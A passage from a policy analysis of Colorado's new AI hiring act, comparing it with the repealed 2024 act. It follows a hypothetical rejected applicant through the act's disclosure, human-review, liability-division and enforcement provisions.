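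### The applicant under each act

Suppose the new act is in force and the employer rejects the applicant who scored 41 points on 1 March 2027. The employer must give her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it by 31 March. If she asks for more, the employer has 15 days to reply. The Senate's text entitles her to the tool's name, version and developer, and to the types and sources of personal data it used. She might learn that the tool used "employment history from your CV", but not that her two years of caring for a parent lowered her score by 12 points. She might have learned that through the 2024 act's right to the principal reasons for the decision.

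Her right to correct data won't help either, because it covers factual mistakes but not opinions, predictions or scores, and the gap in her CV is real. The right is more useful to someone whose file contains another person's CV by mistake.

Human review is her best chance. If she asks on 31 March, the employer must confirm her request within ten days and finish the review within 45, by 15 May. Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in the review, so the employer can't pass her complaint to a second model. A trained reviewer who reads her application and knows the principal factors behind the score should see the gap and the reason for it. But by 15 May, 75 days will have passed since the rejection, and the Senate's text doesn't require the employer to keep the job open.

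The employer may also refuse a review, because the right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) says the adopted rules specify when companies can decline. The reviews would take about 240 hours, based on the earlier estimate for appeals. An employer with the resources to interview 500 people would have trouble calling that unreasonable, but a small charity with one part-time recruiter might not.

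The 200 others who lost points the same way get their own notices and may ask for reviews, but nobody has to look for them. The developer must disclose limitations it knows about, so one that never tests how its tool treats career gaps has nothing to disclose about them. Even if the reviewer reinstates the applicant and works out why she scored 41, the new act doesn't require the employer to check the other files or change the tool.

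Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to review the tool within a year. A test with pairs of CVs would have exposed the penalty, and the duty of reasonable care would then have given the employer a strong reason to remove it if it amounted to discrimination. But the act covered legally protected groups, such as women, and not carers as such. An employer that compared only the average results of men and women might have found a modest difference and looked no further. Even a successful review would have helped mainly later applicants, and this applicant would still have had to appeal.

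So the new act gives her roughly the same individual remedy as the old one, with tighter deadlines but possibly a poorer explanation. The other 200 lose the only duty that might have led someone to find them without a complaint.

### Dividing the fault

The new act sets out how courts should divide fault in discrimination cases brought under existing Colorado law, but it creates no new right to sue. The Senate's text makes each company liable in proportion to its share of the fault.

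Suppose the career-gap penalty falls mostly on women, a group of them sues, and the court finds the developer 60% at fault for its training data and the employer 40% at fault for ignoring obvious signs. The bill gives the women no new right to recover the whole sum from either company. If the developer has gone bankrupt, they could therefore lose its 60%, as claimants could under the British asbestos ruling of 2006.

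A developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. An employer that chose accountants with a tool meant for ranking warehouse workers would bear the developer's share of the liability as well as its own. The same would probably be true of an employer that ranked CVs with an ordinary chatbot, and the chatbot's maker wouldn't owe that employer any documentation. Developers therefore have a reason to describe the intended use narrowly, and employers have a reason to read the description before they buy.

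The Senate's text also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Without this rule, a large developer could use its standard contract to shift its share of the liability onto every employer that signed. An exception protects developers whose customers misuse a properly documented tool. Complying with the act is not a defence under other laws, so Colorado is stricter here than Texas, which protects developers that follow a recognised risk framework.

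These rules help the applicant only if she can prove unlawful discrimination. If the tool scored her wrongly because of a random error in an update, there is no legal fault to divide under them.

### Enforcement so far

Neither act has produced an enforcement case. In December 2026 Staney reported that the adopted rules were not yet final and that a court order in xAI's lawsuit still barred enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, also described enforcement as suspended. KPA, a workplace compliance company, instead considers that the new act removed the lawsuit's immediate practical effect by replacing the law that xAI had challenged. The two later accounts, by Staney and Mills, agree that enforcement is suspended, so employers probably face the new duties on 1 January without an immediate threat of penalties.

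Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, though the Senate's text lets him skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The same text gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of a full-time job. With so little staff, he will depend heavily on complaints, as New York did. Colorado's job applicants should at least be better informed than New York's, because employers must write to them after rejecting them.

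No employer ever had to carry out the 2024 act's duties, so the repeal isn't evidence that lifecycle duties fail. The near-unanimous vote also doesn't show that human review on request works better. The repeal does suggest that lifecycle duties are politically hard to keep when businesses can see the costs and nobody has yet measured the benefits, although the lawsuit makes it hard to say how much the lobbying mattered.

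Under the Senate's text, the attorney general must report each year, starting in January 2028, how many cases he has brought and how many companies he has given time to comply. These reports should provide some evidence about enforcement, but to learn whether the reviews correct mistakes, Colorado would also need to know how many people requested one and how many decisions changed. For example, if 475 applicants requested reviews and the employer reversed 60 rejections, an inspector would have good reason to test the tool. The bill requires employers to keep records for three years but not to publish these numbers.
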